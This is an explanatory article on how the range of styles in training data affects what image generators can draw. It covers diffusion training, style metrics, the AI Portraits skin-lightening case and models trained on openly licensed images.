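# How the range of styles in training data shapes what image generators can draw

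## How an image model learns style from its training images

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or FLUX, is a computer program that produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. It learns to use line, colour and texture from its training images, typically hundreds of millions or billions of captioned pictures that developers gather largely from the web. Developers do not write rules for drawing a woodcut or a watercolour. When a model draws badly in some style, or gives every picture the same gloss, the training images are the first thing to suspect, but the wording of the prompt, later rounds of training and chance can all produce the same result. Telling these causes apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

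### Learning to remove noise

Most current systems are diffusion models or close relatives of them. Training starts from a captioned image. The training program mixes random noise into it, like static on an old television, and a neural network has to estimate the noise. *Reusing Computation in Text-to-Image Diffusion for Efficient Generation of Image Sets* (2025) gives the usual recipe. If x is the image and ε the noise, the noisy version is

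x_t = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

where α runs from 1 (the untouched picture) down to 0 (pure static). The network receives x_t, the noise level and the caption, and outputs a guess at ε. Training then adjusts the network's weights to shrink the squared difference between the guess and the true noise, and repeats this across the whole collection at every level of noise. A good guess requires a great deal of information about pictures. Where static hides half a dog, the right answer depends on what fur looks like, and on whether this fur comes from a camera or from black lines cut in a block of wood.

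Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure static, and the network removes a little of the noise at a time until a picture remains. Different static gives a different picture for the same prompt. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) uses newer models based on a variant called flow matching, which blends image and noise along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction of that line. These models still learn their style from their training images.

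The caption steers all this because it lowers the error. Static over "a woodcut of a dog" and static over "a photo of a dog" call for different guesses, so a network that makes use of the caption guesses better than one that ignores it. Developers then strengthen the effect with a trick called guidance. During a small part of training they blank the caption (10% of the time for the models trained on *MONET* (2026), an open image dataset), so the network also learns to remove noise with no caption at all. At generation time the program makes both guesses and exaggerates the difference between them:

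guess = guess without prompt + w × (guess with prompt − guess without prompt)

with w above 1. The pictures follow the prompt more closely as a result. They also stop being a faithful sample of the training data.

### Parts, stages and adapters

Abdulrahman and colleagues describe current models as having three parts. The text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, the denoising network removes noise guided by those numbers, and an autoencoder translates between pixels and the compressed form in which the network works. The text encoder is usually an existing language model or CLIP, a model that represents images and texts in one space, with pictures close to their descriptions. Developers may freeze the encoder or train it along with the rest. Either way, it limits how well a prompt can control the image. If it turns "woodcut" and "engraving" into nearly the same numbers, the denoising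 network will struggle to treat them differently, however many of each it trained on.

Abdulrahman and colleagues left Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium unchanged and had a large language model rewrite the prompts to spell out what they imply. The rewrite of "a cherry tree in winter" adds bare branches, snow and the absence of blossoms. On five benchmarks of prompts that need this sort of inference, the share of requirements the images met rose from 37.7% to 50.8%. The model could therefore already draw a good part of what it had got wrong, but needed more explicit prompts to do so. The experiment tested content, not style, but the same mechanism could also apply to style.

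Training proceeds in stages, and pretraining is the first and largest. In *Krea 2 Technical Report*, which describes one company's recent model, Lee, Millon and colleagues put its early phase at billions of images and describe pretraining as the stage that establishes the match between text and image and the model's range of styles. Their next stage, midtraining, uses sources that they picked for good stylistic coverage and quality. They follow it with supervised fine-tuning on a small set that they chose by hand. Fine-tuning sets can be much larger. The one for *Mage-Flow* (2026), another recent model, holds 150 million images, which its developers chose with stricter aesthetic filters. Preference tuning comes last and pushes the model towards images that people, or a model of their taste, score highly. The later stages use far fewer images than pretraining, but they act on a model that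 already works and can shift what it draws by default.

An adapter is a small set of weights that a user adds to a finished model and trains on a few images, so that the model can do something it could not do before. The common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a large matrix of weights W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, giving W + BA. If W is 3,000 by 3,000, it has nine million entries, and two thin matrices of width 16 add 96,000, or about 1%. In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) trained adapters for single artists on FLUX.1-dev and used a computed measure of style to compare the generated images with the work of 89 artists. Before the training, none of the images made for Hokusai or Monet were closest to the intended artist. With the adapters, 8% of the Hokusai images and 27% of the Monet images were, and the adapter for the printmaker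 Sharaku reached 97%. These results may differ so much because some adapters teach a style better than others, or because the measure recognises some styles better than others. Frochte's other tests suggest that the measure explains at least some of the difference.

### Where style ends and content begins

Style is how a picture is made and looks: its medium, line, colour, texture and degree of realism. Content is what it depicts. The distinction works well enough in cases like a woodcut and a photograph of the same dog, which have the same content but different styles.

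The distinction between style and content quickly becomes unclear when applied to artists' work. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) point out in *The Cow of Rembrandt* that style has no universally accepted definition, and that elements such as composition and perspective overlap with content. In training, the network gets a picture and a caption, but no labels for which words describe the subject and which describe the style.

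Ferrara and colleagues tested whether a model separates content from style. They combined 80 everyday things with 50 artists and movements in four phrasings, ran the resulting 16,000 prompts through Stable Diffusion XL, and mapped which regions of each image each word influenced most. On average, the content word and the style word influenced different regions, with less overlap than other pairs of words in the same prompt. Rembrandt was the only one of 23 artists for whom the overlap was greater. Given the prompt "a cow with Rembrandt style", the model put clothes on the cow. Overlap is an odd measure of separation, though, because a style such as woodcut should affect the subject as well as the background, and a map of where a word acted doesn't show whether it changed the texture or added an object.

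In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) offer a working definition of style as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or a movement. This definition implicitly allows subject matter to count as style. When Frochte compared painters by their portraits alone, the number whose work the measure could not distinguish from another painter's rose from 10 to 17 of 99, so part of what separates one painter from another is evidently what they chose to paint. A model that puts water lilies into every "Monet" has therefore learned something true about Monet. The same defense does not apply to a medium such as woodcut, which can show any subject.

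### Four ways of getting style wrong

A *missing style* is a style the model cannot render because its training images included too few examples of it. For example, someone asks for a woodcut and gets a brownish photograph with some hatching over it, and rewording the prompt doesn't help.

*Style override* can look like a missing style, but here the model can render the style and drifts back to its default, the look it gives when the prompt names no style. For example, a request for a rough pencil sketch may produce a smooth, fully shaded illustration, while a longer prompt that mentions loose lines and bare paper gets a proper sketch from the same model. Rewording the prompt is a practical test because it can bring back a style that the default has displaced but cannot supply one the model never learned. If a sketch appears, the model can draw one, but repeated failures don't show that it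 can't, since a different prompt might still work. Success with an adapter is even weaker evidence of the original model's ability, because the adapter brings in new training images.

*Entanglement* occurs when a model reproduces a style along with the subjects, faces or moods that usually accompanied it in training. When Ferrara and colleagues asked for a carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, the image also included a woman.

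A model has a *narrow default* when prompts that don't specify a style nearly always produce the same look. The blog essay *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) describes a common default look as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and too much background blur, and finds it in products from Midjourney, Google and OpenAI. Lee and colleagues also write that many systems have converged on a narrow set of default aesthetics, though they are promoting their own model as the remedy. A user who always names a style may never run into this failure.

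### A thousand dogs

Suppose a training set holds 1,000 pictures captioned "a dog": 900 photographs, 90 digital paintings and 10 woodcuts. If a model reproduces these proportions exactly, it will draw a woodcut for the prompt "a dog" once in 100 tries on average.

If each picture has a 1% chance of being a woodcut, the chance that 100 pictures include none is 0.99 to the power 100. About 37% of people who ran this test would therefore see no woodcut, and some of them would report that the model cannot make one. It takes about 300 pictures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

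Real models do not copy the shares exactly. Suppose a later step exaggerates them by squaring each share and rescaling so that they add up to one. Squaring is an arbitrary choice, but any sharpening works in the same direction. Photographs go from 90% to 99%, digital paintings fall from 9% to about 1%, and woodcuts fall from one picture in 100 to about one in 8,000. The model may still be able to draw woodcuts as well as before, but someone who types "a dog" will almost never get one.

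Putting "woodcut" in the prompt asks a different question. The prompt "a dog" asks what dog pictures generally look like, and 1% is part of the answer. The prompt "a woodcut of a dog" asks what pictures with *that* description look like, and nearly all of those are woodcuts, however rare they are in the collection:

P(woodcut | "a dog") = 0.01

P(woodcut | "a woodcut of a dog") ≈ 1, if the model has learned the word

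The result now depends on whether the ten woodcut dogs, together with the woodcuts of ships and saints elsewhere in the collection, were enough to teach the network what such lines look like and which word goes with them. That depends more on the number of woodcuts than on their share of the collection. A 1% share is ten woodcuts in a collection of a thousand images, but ten million in a collection of a billion. A model could therefore draw a style very well when asked and still almost never use it unasked.

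What the network learns about a style also depends on the captions. If all ten woodcuts are captioned only "a dog", the network learns that dogs sometimes consist of black lines, but it learns nothing about the word "woodcut". If somebody relabels them "a woodcut of a dog", the word gains ten examples, but the caption "a dog" now covers 990 pictures, none of them woodcuts. More descriptive captions therefore make a style easier to request, but also make it rarer in images generated from prompts that don't mention it. Lee and colleagues train mostly on long, detailed captions, with shorter ones mixed in throughout, so their model should show both effects.

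### What the usual measures can miss

A person can count the woodcuts among 100 pictures of dogs by eye, but experiments with tens of thousands of images need a computed score. Three such scores recur in this field.

The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt. CLIP turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two. It is good at detecting whether a dog is present but poor at much else. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) lists wrong spatial relations, attributes on the wrong object, word order and negation among the things it tends to miss. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) argues that it also favours simple, literal pictures over richly detailed ones. A clean photograph of a dog already satisfies much of the prompt "a woodcut of a dog", so it can get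 a respectable score despite being in the wrong medium.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a whole batch of generated images with a batch of real ones. An older image-recognition network, Inception-v3, turns every image into a vector. FID then summarises each batch by its mean μ and its covariance Σ, which records how the vectors spread, and computes

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

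with r for real and g for generated. Lower is better. *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) identifies the basic mismatch: training for recognition teaches a network to disregard texture and sharpness, since a dog is a dog in any light. Texture is a large part of style. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, show how far the number can part from what people see. Real photographs that they held back from the reference set score 1.68, and many recent generators score around or below 1.5, which on paper makes them more realistic than reality. When Yang and colleagues trained a generator directly on FID they got it down to 0.81, and other versions with much worse scores drew better-formed objects.

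FID also barely changes when a model loses a rare style. If the model in the dog example stopped drawing woodcuts, the mean of its output would move by only a hundredth of the distance between woodcuts and everything else. The first term squares that shift, which makes it a ten-thousandth of the squared distance. The covariance term would change too, but the loss of one picture in a hundred is easy to miss in the total.

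The Contrastive Style Descriptor, or CSD, is the only one of the three designed for style. Somepalli and colleagues took CLIP's image encoder and trained it further on 511,921 images with 3,840 tags for artists, media and movements. The network turns each image into a vector, and training moves two vectors closer together if their images share any tag and further apart if they share none. The network also learns to match altered copies of the same image. Blurring the copies and shifting their colours, as is usual, would train it to ignore those differences, so Somepalli and colleagues used only flips, rotations and changes of size. The cosine between two vectors measures how similar the images are in style. On a collection of paintings by 1,119 artists, the nearest match was by the right artist 64.6% of the time, against 59.4% for plain CLIP of the same size. Thirty untrained people did worse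 than CSD on a separate matching test.

That is a good result for a hard task, but it leaves many errors. CSD confuses Monet, Sisley and Loiseau, who all painted similar landscapes. Frochte found that for 20 of 89 artists, the artist's works were typically closer to some other artist's works than to each other. Only three of the 20 cases are statistically clear on their own, so the list of names is unreliable, but two larger collections gave comparable rates when he matched them for size. He also found that CSD does not separate artist from technique. All the Goya works in his collection were etchings, and when he asked image models for etchings of Goya's subjects without naming Goya, all 18 results scored closest to Goya. A high score there reflects the etching technique, so it is useless for judging whether a model can imitate Goya, though it is a fairly good guide to whether the model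 can produce an etching at all.

CSD may be less accurate outside fine art. In *World Editing* (2026), nine people with gaming experience judged whether 40 generated textures fitted a game's art style. CSD agreed with the majority barely better than chance (0.54, where 0.5 is chance), though the test was small. *MegaStyle* (2026), which offers a competing measure, reports that CSD still relies on content when it matches styles. CSD was also trained only on images that had passed an aesthetic predictor, a model that scores pictures for attractiveness, so it probably saw the fewest examples of styles that such predictors score low.

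### Three possible answers

One explanation for why image models fail at some styles is that their training data covers too few of them. On this view, a model needs style coverage, meaning that its training set includes a range of styles in more than trace amounts. A model that draws woodcuts badly should improve with more woodcuts in pretraining, while rewording the prompt should help little.

Another possibility is that a model relies mostly on general visual knowledge to learn a style. A network that has learned edges, shadows and dogs from photographs may need only a handful of woodcuts to learn the woodcut style. If so, a model with almost no art in its pretraining data should learn a new style with a small adapter about as well as one pretrained on a large amount of art.

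Later tuning may instead be the main reason a model fails to draw woodcuts. If so, the model learned the style in pretraining, and the version saved at that point should draw woodcuts from prompts that no longer produce them in the finished model. Comparing the two versions would test this.

The answers can each be right about a different failure. A missing style points to the data, style override points to later tuning, and a narrow default could come from either, as the dogs show. Entanglement is also a data problem, but more pictures won't necessarily fix it, because a collection could include every painting Kirchner made and still not contain a carrot on its own.

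## AI Portraits, a generator trained on Renaissance paintings

In July 2019 a website called AI Portraits Ars began turning visitors' selfies into pictures that looked like classical oil paintings. According to My Modern Met, an art and culture site, its makers were Mauro Martino, Emanuele Del Sozzo and Owen Cornec of the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, Luca Stornaiuolo of the Politecnico di Milano, and Liza Gazeeva. Visitors could not enter a prompt or choose a style. Uploading the same photograph again gave an identical result, according to The Next Web's *This site turns your selfies into Renaissance portraits with AI* (2019).

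The generated paintings were convincing, but they tended to omit people's smiles and showed some people with dark skin as pale. Both faults look like entanglement, meaning that the tool learned the sitters' skin color and expressions as part of the style of the old portraits.

### What the tool learned from

Accounts of the training images differ. The Next Web reports 45,000 portraits, from the Early Renaissance to the contemporary period, while My Modern Met dates all 45,000 to the 15th century. IBM Research told the technology site Motherboard that there were 15,000, predominantly Western European Renaissance works. The makers' own explanation survives in part because a forum user, willyyr, copied it into *AI Portraits*, a discussion thread from that month. In it, the makers mention "tens of thousands of paintings", from the Early Renaissance to contemporary art, and acknowledge that a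 collection from the Western tradition has a strong bias.

The usual description of the training set, 45,000 Renaissance portraits of mostly white people, is uncertain. The number may be wrong, and the collection probably included some later paintings. "Mostly white" is a safe guess for European portraits, but none of these accounts gives a count of the sitters. If the makers' description is right, the collection covered several centuries of styles but a much narrower range of people.

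### Why the faces changed

AI Portraits was a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the leading kind of image generator before diffusion models. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces pictures. The discriminator receives a mixture of real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each one is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make better estimates, and adjusts the generator to produce pictures that the discriminator rates as real. In the standard version, if the two kinds of picture are equally common, the best possible estimate for a picture x is

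D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_generated(x))

where the two p's are how often such a picture occurs in the collection and in the generator's output. Suppose that 2% of the painted sitters smile and that half of the generated ones do, because half of the visitors smiled for their selfies. (These numbers are invented.) If the discriminator had only the smile to go on, it would give a smiling picture a probability of 0.02 / 0.52, or about 4%, of being a real painting. An unsmiling one would get 0.98 / 1.48, or 66%. Training therefore pushes the generator to close people's mouths, and the pressure stops only when 2% of its pictures smile. The same arithmetic applies to skin colour, or to the shape of a nose.

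Designers can counter this by adding a penalty for departing from the photograph, but the makers of AI Portraits wanted a good deal of departure. Creative Bloq's *Forget FaceApp, this tool turns your face into a masterpiece* quotes their claim that the tool "creates new forms", unlike style transfer, an older technique that usually changes a photograph's colours strongly and leaves the features alone. Redrawing the features can make the portrait look like a different person.

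The evidence that AI Portraits tends to leave out smiles is fairly good, since its makers pointed this out themselves. They invited visitors to upload a laughing photograph to test this. They explained that portrait painters rarely showed smiles, which people associated with comic scenes and which can seem to distort the face. The Next Web's reporter saw few smiles in the results and no wide, toothy ones.

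The only evidence that the app changed skin colour is individual complaints and pictures. Morgan Sung, a reporter at Mashable, wrote that it "whitened my skin to an unearthly pale tone", gave her flat nose a prominent bridge and replaced her hooded eyes. AfroTech's *These Researchers Are Using Art to Make a Point About AI Bias* reports that other users noticed the same thing. These accounts show that the fault occurred, but not how often, or whether pale users' faces changed just as much in other ways.

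IBM blamed the strong changes of colour and shape on "the style, not the algorithm". The style might explain a shift in colour, since a warm, dark palette changes everyone's skin, but it doesn't explain the change to Sung's nose. Motherboard also objected that Renaissance painters did portray Africans, citing a 2013 report from the Walters Art Museum in Baltimore that describes portraits of African slaves, artisans, aristocrats and diplomats. Oil paint and Renaissance lighting can show brown skin well. IBM's defence is stronger for smiles, because a solemn face was a convention of the genre and someone who asks for a Renaissance portrait may well want one. But the training process cannot distinguish conventions of the genre, such as a closed mouth, from features of the people painted, such as pale skin.

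### Causal diagrams for an art collection

Ramya Srinivasan and Kanji Uchino, of Fujitsu Laboratories of America, tried to formalize this distinction in *Biases in Generative Art* (2020). They used causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first influences the second. Two of their ten case studies are about AI Portraits.

Their basic diagram starts with an arrow from the artist to the artwork. If style is what the artist contributes, a style model should learn this arrow. They then add the art movement (which here includes the period), the genre and the material, each with arrows to both the artist and the artwork. The movement also influences the material. These additions create "backdoor" routes between the artist and the artwork. Van Gogh's name and a wheat field may appear together in a collection because of how he painted, or because he worked in a genre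 and a movement where fields were common. A model that only learns which things occur together mixes up these two reasons.

The standard remedy is to ask what the artwork would look like if one could set the artist and leave everything else alone, written do(artist). If the diagram is right and all of these influences are on record, the answer is

P(artwork | do(artist)) = Σ P(artwork | artist, genre, movement, material) × P(genre, movement, material)

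with the sum running over every combination of genre, movement and material. The last factor is how common each combination is overall. An ordinary average would use how common it is among that artist's own works.

ArtGAN, a 2017 system, produced greyish pictures in the style of Gustave Doré, and its developers took the greyness as a sign that it had learned his preferences. But the Dorés in the collection were mostly engravings, and he also painted in colour. In an invented example, engravings make up 90% of the Dorés and 20% of the whole collection, and 95% of his engravings and 10% of his paintings are grey. On an ordinary average, 87% of his work is grey (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10). Weighting his engravings and paintings by each medium's share of the whole collection lowers the figure to 27% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10), so most of the grey in this example comes from the medium.

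The correction only works if there are at least some Doré paintings. Without them, the second term is undefined, and no formula can separate Doré's own style from the effects of the medium. Frochte's Goya set has the same problem because it contains only etchings.

Srinivasan and Uchino then add the artist's emotions, which influence both artist and artwork and which no dataset records. This makes the correction impossible, so they conclude that nobody can accurately model an artist's true style. That follows only if style includes what the artist felt and meant. The conclusion is much too strong if style means the look of a picture, which is the sense that matters for most image generators.

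Srinivasan and Uchino's account of how pictures get into a collection bears most directly on AI Portraits. They add a marker S, which is 1 for pictures the curators selected and 0 for the rest. An arrow runs from the artwork to S because the kind of picture affects whether the curators select it. A model trains only on pictures with S = 1, so it learns how portraits look from the selected ones alone. Reweighting could correct this only if every path between the artwork and S could be blocked, and a direct arrow can't be blocked. Reweighting a collection of portraits of pale sitters therefore won't reveal how the same painters would have painted dark-skinned ones, which requires adding pictures, or information from elsewhere.

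Of the two treatments of AI Portraits, the one outlined above is better. In it, the artwork is an original painting, and the arrow from the artwork to the selection makes sense. In the other, the artwork is the picture the tool generates, but the arrow still runs from the artwork to the selection. That is backwards, because the curators chose the paintings before the tool had generated anything.

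### Faults in other tools

The remaining case studies suggest that a style can go wrong in ways that have little to do with who is in the collection. Srinivasan and Uchino used DeepArt, a style-transfer site, to redo Fernand Léger's Cubist *Propellers* in the style of a Futurist painting of an armoured train by Gino Severini. Futurists painted movement, but the propellers still looked motionless. When they gave a realist portrait by Mary Cassatt the style of the Expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner, the colours changed but the face kept its proportions, although distorted faces are a large part of Kirchner's style. In both cases DeepArt changed too little of the drawing, which is nearly the opposite of the fault in AI Portraits, where the generator changed too much of the person.

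Another app, GoArt, turned the face in Clementine Hunter's *Black Matriarch* red in its "Expressionism" setting, but changed the colour of a pale Renaissance sculpture of a boy much less. Srinivasan and Uchino see this as a potential racial bias. They may be right, but one painting and one sculpture differ in many ways besides skin colour, and a filter that tints dark areas more heavily would give the same result without having learned anything from portraits.

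All ten cases have this weakness to some degree. Srinivasan and Uchino chose the cases to illustrate kinds of bias, so the selection doesn't show how common the faults are. They based their diagrams on art-historical assumptions, and acknowledge that other experts might draw them differently and that one case can involve several biases. They did not retrain any of the tools on different pictures. They rely on press reports for the make-up of the AI Portraits collection, including the Motherboard article, but they give its size as 45,000 portraits and the article gives 15,000.

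### The collection, the method or the design

The missing experiment is to retrain the same tool on a collection with more varied sitters and give it the same selfies. Without that test, it is unclear whether the fault lies in the collection, the GAN, or the decision to let the tool redraw faces so freely.

An earlier version by Martino and Stornaiuolo offers a rough comparison. McCall (2018), in *Want To Have Your Portrait "Painted" By A Machine?*, found that its portraits looked heavily airbrushed. Martino and Stornaiuolo had trained it on millions of photographs of actors, and they write on Northeastern University's *AI Portraits* page that the actors' faces re-emerge in the results. Each version's portraits therefore resembled the images it was trained on, which suggests that the collection caused the resemblance. But they also write that they deliberately kept the portraits from resembling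 the visitor too closely, which is a design choice, and neither collection was broad.

An experiment on photographs provides better evidence. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) trained one type of GAN on three sets of 12,000 faces, in which 80%, 50% or 20% of the people appeared Black and the rest white. The generated faces kept each mix, within the margin of error, so the training set alone can determine the racial mix of the generated faces.

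They also tested truncation, a common setting that improves picture quality by pulling each face towards the average one. If w is the list of numbers from which the generator draws a face, and w̄ is its average, truncation replaces w with

w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where ψ = 1 changes nothing and ψ = 0 gives the average face every time. In a GAN trained on a popular set of web photographs, 4% of the generated faces appeared Black without truncation, and none did at ψ = 0.5. People judging the images preferred the truncated ones. A developer who adjusted this setting by eye could therefore remove a minority from the output without touching the training data.

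Other GANs exaggerate an imbalance even without that setting. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (2020) started with faces that were already mostly white and male, and the generated faces were even more so. The same shift appeared when a GAN restyled celebrities to look like engineering professors, a task close to what AI Portraits did.

AI Gahaku, a similar Renaissance tool from 2020, also lightened people's skin. My Modern Met reports that its developer acknowledged the bias and hoped to fix it with more varied training data. That fix is plausible, but on this evidence it might have been incomplete.

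### What has changed since

AI Portraits belongs to an earlier generation of image tools. Current generators usually train on far larger and more mixed collections of captioned images, which include photographs of people with brown skin and people smiling, even if both are rare in the Renaissance paintings. Users can also ask for a laughing woman with dark skin in the style of a Renaissance portrait, which AI Portraits didn't allow. Large collections can still be skewed, because some of the filters that developers use to select training images favour Western art.

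Some image models newer than GANs also lighten skin. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave 84 photographs of people to three recent open image editors, with instructions such as showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. Ratings by AI models showed lighter skin in 62–71% of the 5,040 results, depending on the editor. The rate was 72–75% for Indian and Black sitters and 44% for white ones. Human raters saw a smaller average shift but also found differences between racial groups. None of the instructions named an art style, so old paintings are an unlikely explanation.

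In *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026), most editing models carried out requests about equally well for light and dark skin, but on one of the two photo sets every model made the most unrequested changes to dark-skinned men. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), blush and contouring in generated faces also shift measured skin tone, so the measurement partly reflects how a face is rendered.

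Seo and colleagues also tried describing the sitter's skin, hair and features in the prompt. In the one editor for which they analysed this in detail, apparent race then changed less, mostly for Black and Indian sitters. The size of the improvement is doubtful, because the reductions they list average about 0.87 points, while the editor's average score started only 0.62 points above the minimum. If apparent race did change less, the editor could already preserve these faces but drifted away from them when the prompt didn't describe them. That is closer to style override than to a problem that would need a wider training collection to fix.

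## Generators trained only on openly licensed images or on anime

The makers of AI Portraits collected portraits because they wanted to produce portraits. Some developers of later models use only pictures that anyone may legally reuse, mainly to avoid disputes with artists. Others collect a single kind of drawing, often anime (the style of Japanese animation and comics), so that the model becomes very good at it.

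Pictures that anyone may reuse are either in the public domain or under an open licence. A public-domain picture has no copyright, either because it expired or because the creator gave it up, often with a Creative Commons notice called CC0. Under most other Creative Commons licences, the creator keeps the copyright but permits reuse on conditions, such as crediting the creator or not making money from the picture.

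### CommonCanvas

In *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2024) tried to match Stable Diffusion 2 using only Creative Commons images. Stable Diffusion 2's developers had trained it on LAION, a collection of billions of images from across the web. Gokaslan and colleagues instead used YFCC100M, a list of 100 million openly licensed photographs and other media on Flickr, and downloaded the pictures again at high resolution. They dropped about 30 million whose licences forbid altered versions, leaving 67 million images. Of these, 26 million also permit commercial use.

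Only about 31% of these images came with any text, and much of the text was useless. In an earlier version of *CommonCanvas*, Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues (2023) reported that the most common caption was the camera label "OLYMPUS DIGITAL CAMERA", which appeared 184,889 times. They therefore used BLIP-2, an existing captioning model, to write a short description of every picture.

The new captions leave a lot out. BLIP-2 described a picture of Snoopy as "a black and white cartoon dog with black ears". Gokaslan and colleagues count the missing name as an advantage, because the generator cannot learn to connect it with the drawing. But styles can be lost in the same way, because a generator cannot learn the word "woodcut" from a woodcut captioned only "a dog". According to the model card for CommonCanvas, the model may not generate known artworks because its captions were automatic.

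Before training on the Flickr images, Gokaslan and colleagues tested how many images such a model needs. They trained copies of Stable Diffusion 2 on random subsets of LAION containing 1.1 billion, 90 million, 10 million and 1 million images, and measured FID on MS COCO, a standard set of everyday scenes with human-written captions. The scores were about the same down to 10 million images and got worse at 1 million.

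Their explanation is that the network is too small to benefit from more. In the compressed form that the network works with, a small image consists of 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 numbers. If each of the network's 866 million weights could store one of these numbers, the network could memorise

866,000,000 / 4,096 ≈ 211,000 images

and even allowing for further compression, 67 million images should be far more than it can simply copy. The estimate is very rough, but it fits the drop at 1 million.

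This is good evidence that 67 million images are enough to learn everyday scenes, but much weaker evidence about rare styles. A style that accounts for one image in a million would have about 1,100 examples in the largest subset and 10 in the 10-million-image subset, and the difference would hardly affect a score based on everyday scenes. The subsets were also random, so each had roughly the same mix of styles as LAION, while Flickr has a different mix.

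Gokaslan and colleagues compared the finished models with Stable Diffusion 2 by showing people a prompt and two pictures and asking which they preferred. Their small model is the fairer comparison because it has the same design as Stable Diffusion 2. People preferred its pictures 37% of the time when it had trained on the commercially usable images, and 38% when it had trained on the full set. A larger version, with a network about three times the size, showed no statistically significant difference from Stable Diffusion 2, so models trained on the open collection matched it only with a bigger network. The preference rates cover a mixed set of prompts and are not broken down by style, so a model could match Stable Diffusion 2 overall and still be unable to draw some styles, such as woodcuts.

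Gokaslan and colleagues trained CommonCanvas's image networks from scratch without LAION's images, but its text encoder, OpenCLIP, had learned from LAION's images and captions. CommonCanvas therefore benefits indirectly from those images.

### Why CommonCanvas is weaker on paintings

CommonCanvas did worse than Stable Diffusion 2 on faces, general photography and paintings, as measured by CLIP-FID, a version of FID that uses CLIP in place of the older recognition network. It seems to have done worse on paintings because its training data had few of them. The images came from Flickr, which is mainly a site for photographs. For comparison, *Opt-In Art* (2024) estimates that 33% of the images in one of Stable Diffusion's training sets contain artwork. That paper introduces Blank Canvas Diffusion, a model trained without paintings.

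The captions probably explain part of why CommonCanvas did worse on both paintings and photography, since a shortage of paintings cannot explain the photography result. Gokaslan and colleagues trained another model on 90 million LAION images, with the original captions replaced by BLIP-2's. Although the images came from the same source as before, the results on faces, photography and paintings got considerably worse, while the result on MS COCO did not. The prompts in the three weak categories come from web captions, whose wording differs from BLIP-2's plain sentences. CLIP-FID may also favour models trained on LAION, because CLIP was trained on similar text.

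The experiment does not show how much of the weakness on paintings would remain after accounting for captions. To find out, researchers would need to count the paintings in the Flickr collection and test the model with prompts worded like BLIP-2's captions. Even then, a single score for "paintings" would not show which kinds of painting the model can and cannot produce.

Openly licensed collections also contain more modern imagery than one might expect. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) shows recognisable pictures of Spider-Man, Mickey Mouse, Darth Vader and Iron Man generated by a version of CommonCanvas trained only on commercially usable images. The paper says the training set contains no copyrighted imagery of such characters, but it also prints images of Spider-Man and Mickey Mouse that it labels as dataset instances. These probably come from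 Flickr users who photograph costumes, toys and murals and put an open licence on the photograph. Modern art styles could get into the collection the same way, through pictures of posters and street art.

### What museums and archives supply

Spawning, a company that runs a registry for people who don't want AI developers to train on their work, was stricter and accepted only images whose sources had marked them as public domain or CC0. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Public Domain 12M* that many Creative Commons licences require credit to the creator, and that nobody knows how a generated picture could comply.

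Meyer and colleagues began with about 38 million images. Of these, 23.1 million came from galleries, libraries, archives and museums, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons (the media library behind Wikipedia), and 3.2 million from iNaturalist, where people post photographs of plants and animals. Many of the library images were scans of text-only pages, so they removed 8.7 million of those. They also removed duplicates and very small images, and then the bottom half by aesthetic score. The final set has 12.4 million images.

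Spawning writes in *The Making of PD12M* that it kept almost every medium, from oil paintings to sketches, because it wanted models trained on the set to cover the widest range of styles. Filtering out images with low aesthetic scores may work against that aim. Spawning trained the scoring model on people's ratings and describes its taste as modern. It liked this model partly because museum photographs that include rulers and labels got low scores, and those are sensible to remove. But a preference for modern styles could also lower the scores of rough sketches or stained prints. Spawning gives no counts by medium before and after the filtering, so the set's range of styles is uncertain, even though its sources are unusually well documented.

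Meyer and colleagues generated the captions with an existing model, Florence-2, and deleted the names of artists who were still alive after 1954. They worried that Florence-2 might attach a living artist's name to an older picture that resembled the artist's work. A generator trained on those captions would then respond to the name, and people would wrongly conclude that the artist's work was in the training set. The deletion also makes a recent artist's name of little use as a prompt for older pictures in a similar style.

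Spawning based its own general model, Public Diffusion, on the set. Two of the model's creators discussed it in Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, while it was still training and only a small group of artists had access. Jordan Meyer said there that the set contained about ten corgis, too few for the model to learn the word. Corgis are a subject rather than a style, but ten examples would presumably also be too few for the model to learn a style.

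The developers tagged each picture with its medium. Nick Padgett claimed that the model followed requests for a watercolour or an oil painting more closely than leading models, which tend to drift back to a single look. If he is right, accurate labels can reduce style override even in a small collection. The published evidence is a handful of sample pictures, including one woodland stream in watercolour and again in oils. Spawning has published no measurement of how many styles the model can draw.

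Mitsua Diffusion One, an older model, relied even more on museums. Its developers trained it from scratch on public-domain images and on copyrighted ones whose owners had agreed, according to Willison's *mitsua-diffusion-one*. Most of the data appears to have come from museum collections such as that of the Metropolitan Museum of Art. According to Automaton, a games news site, a later model, Mitsua Likes, was also trained from scratch, using only public-domain and authorised images. Getting permission is one way to add recent styles to an openly sourced collection, but developers have to find artists who agree.

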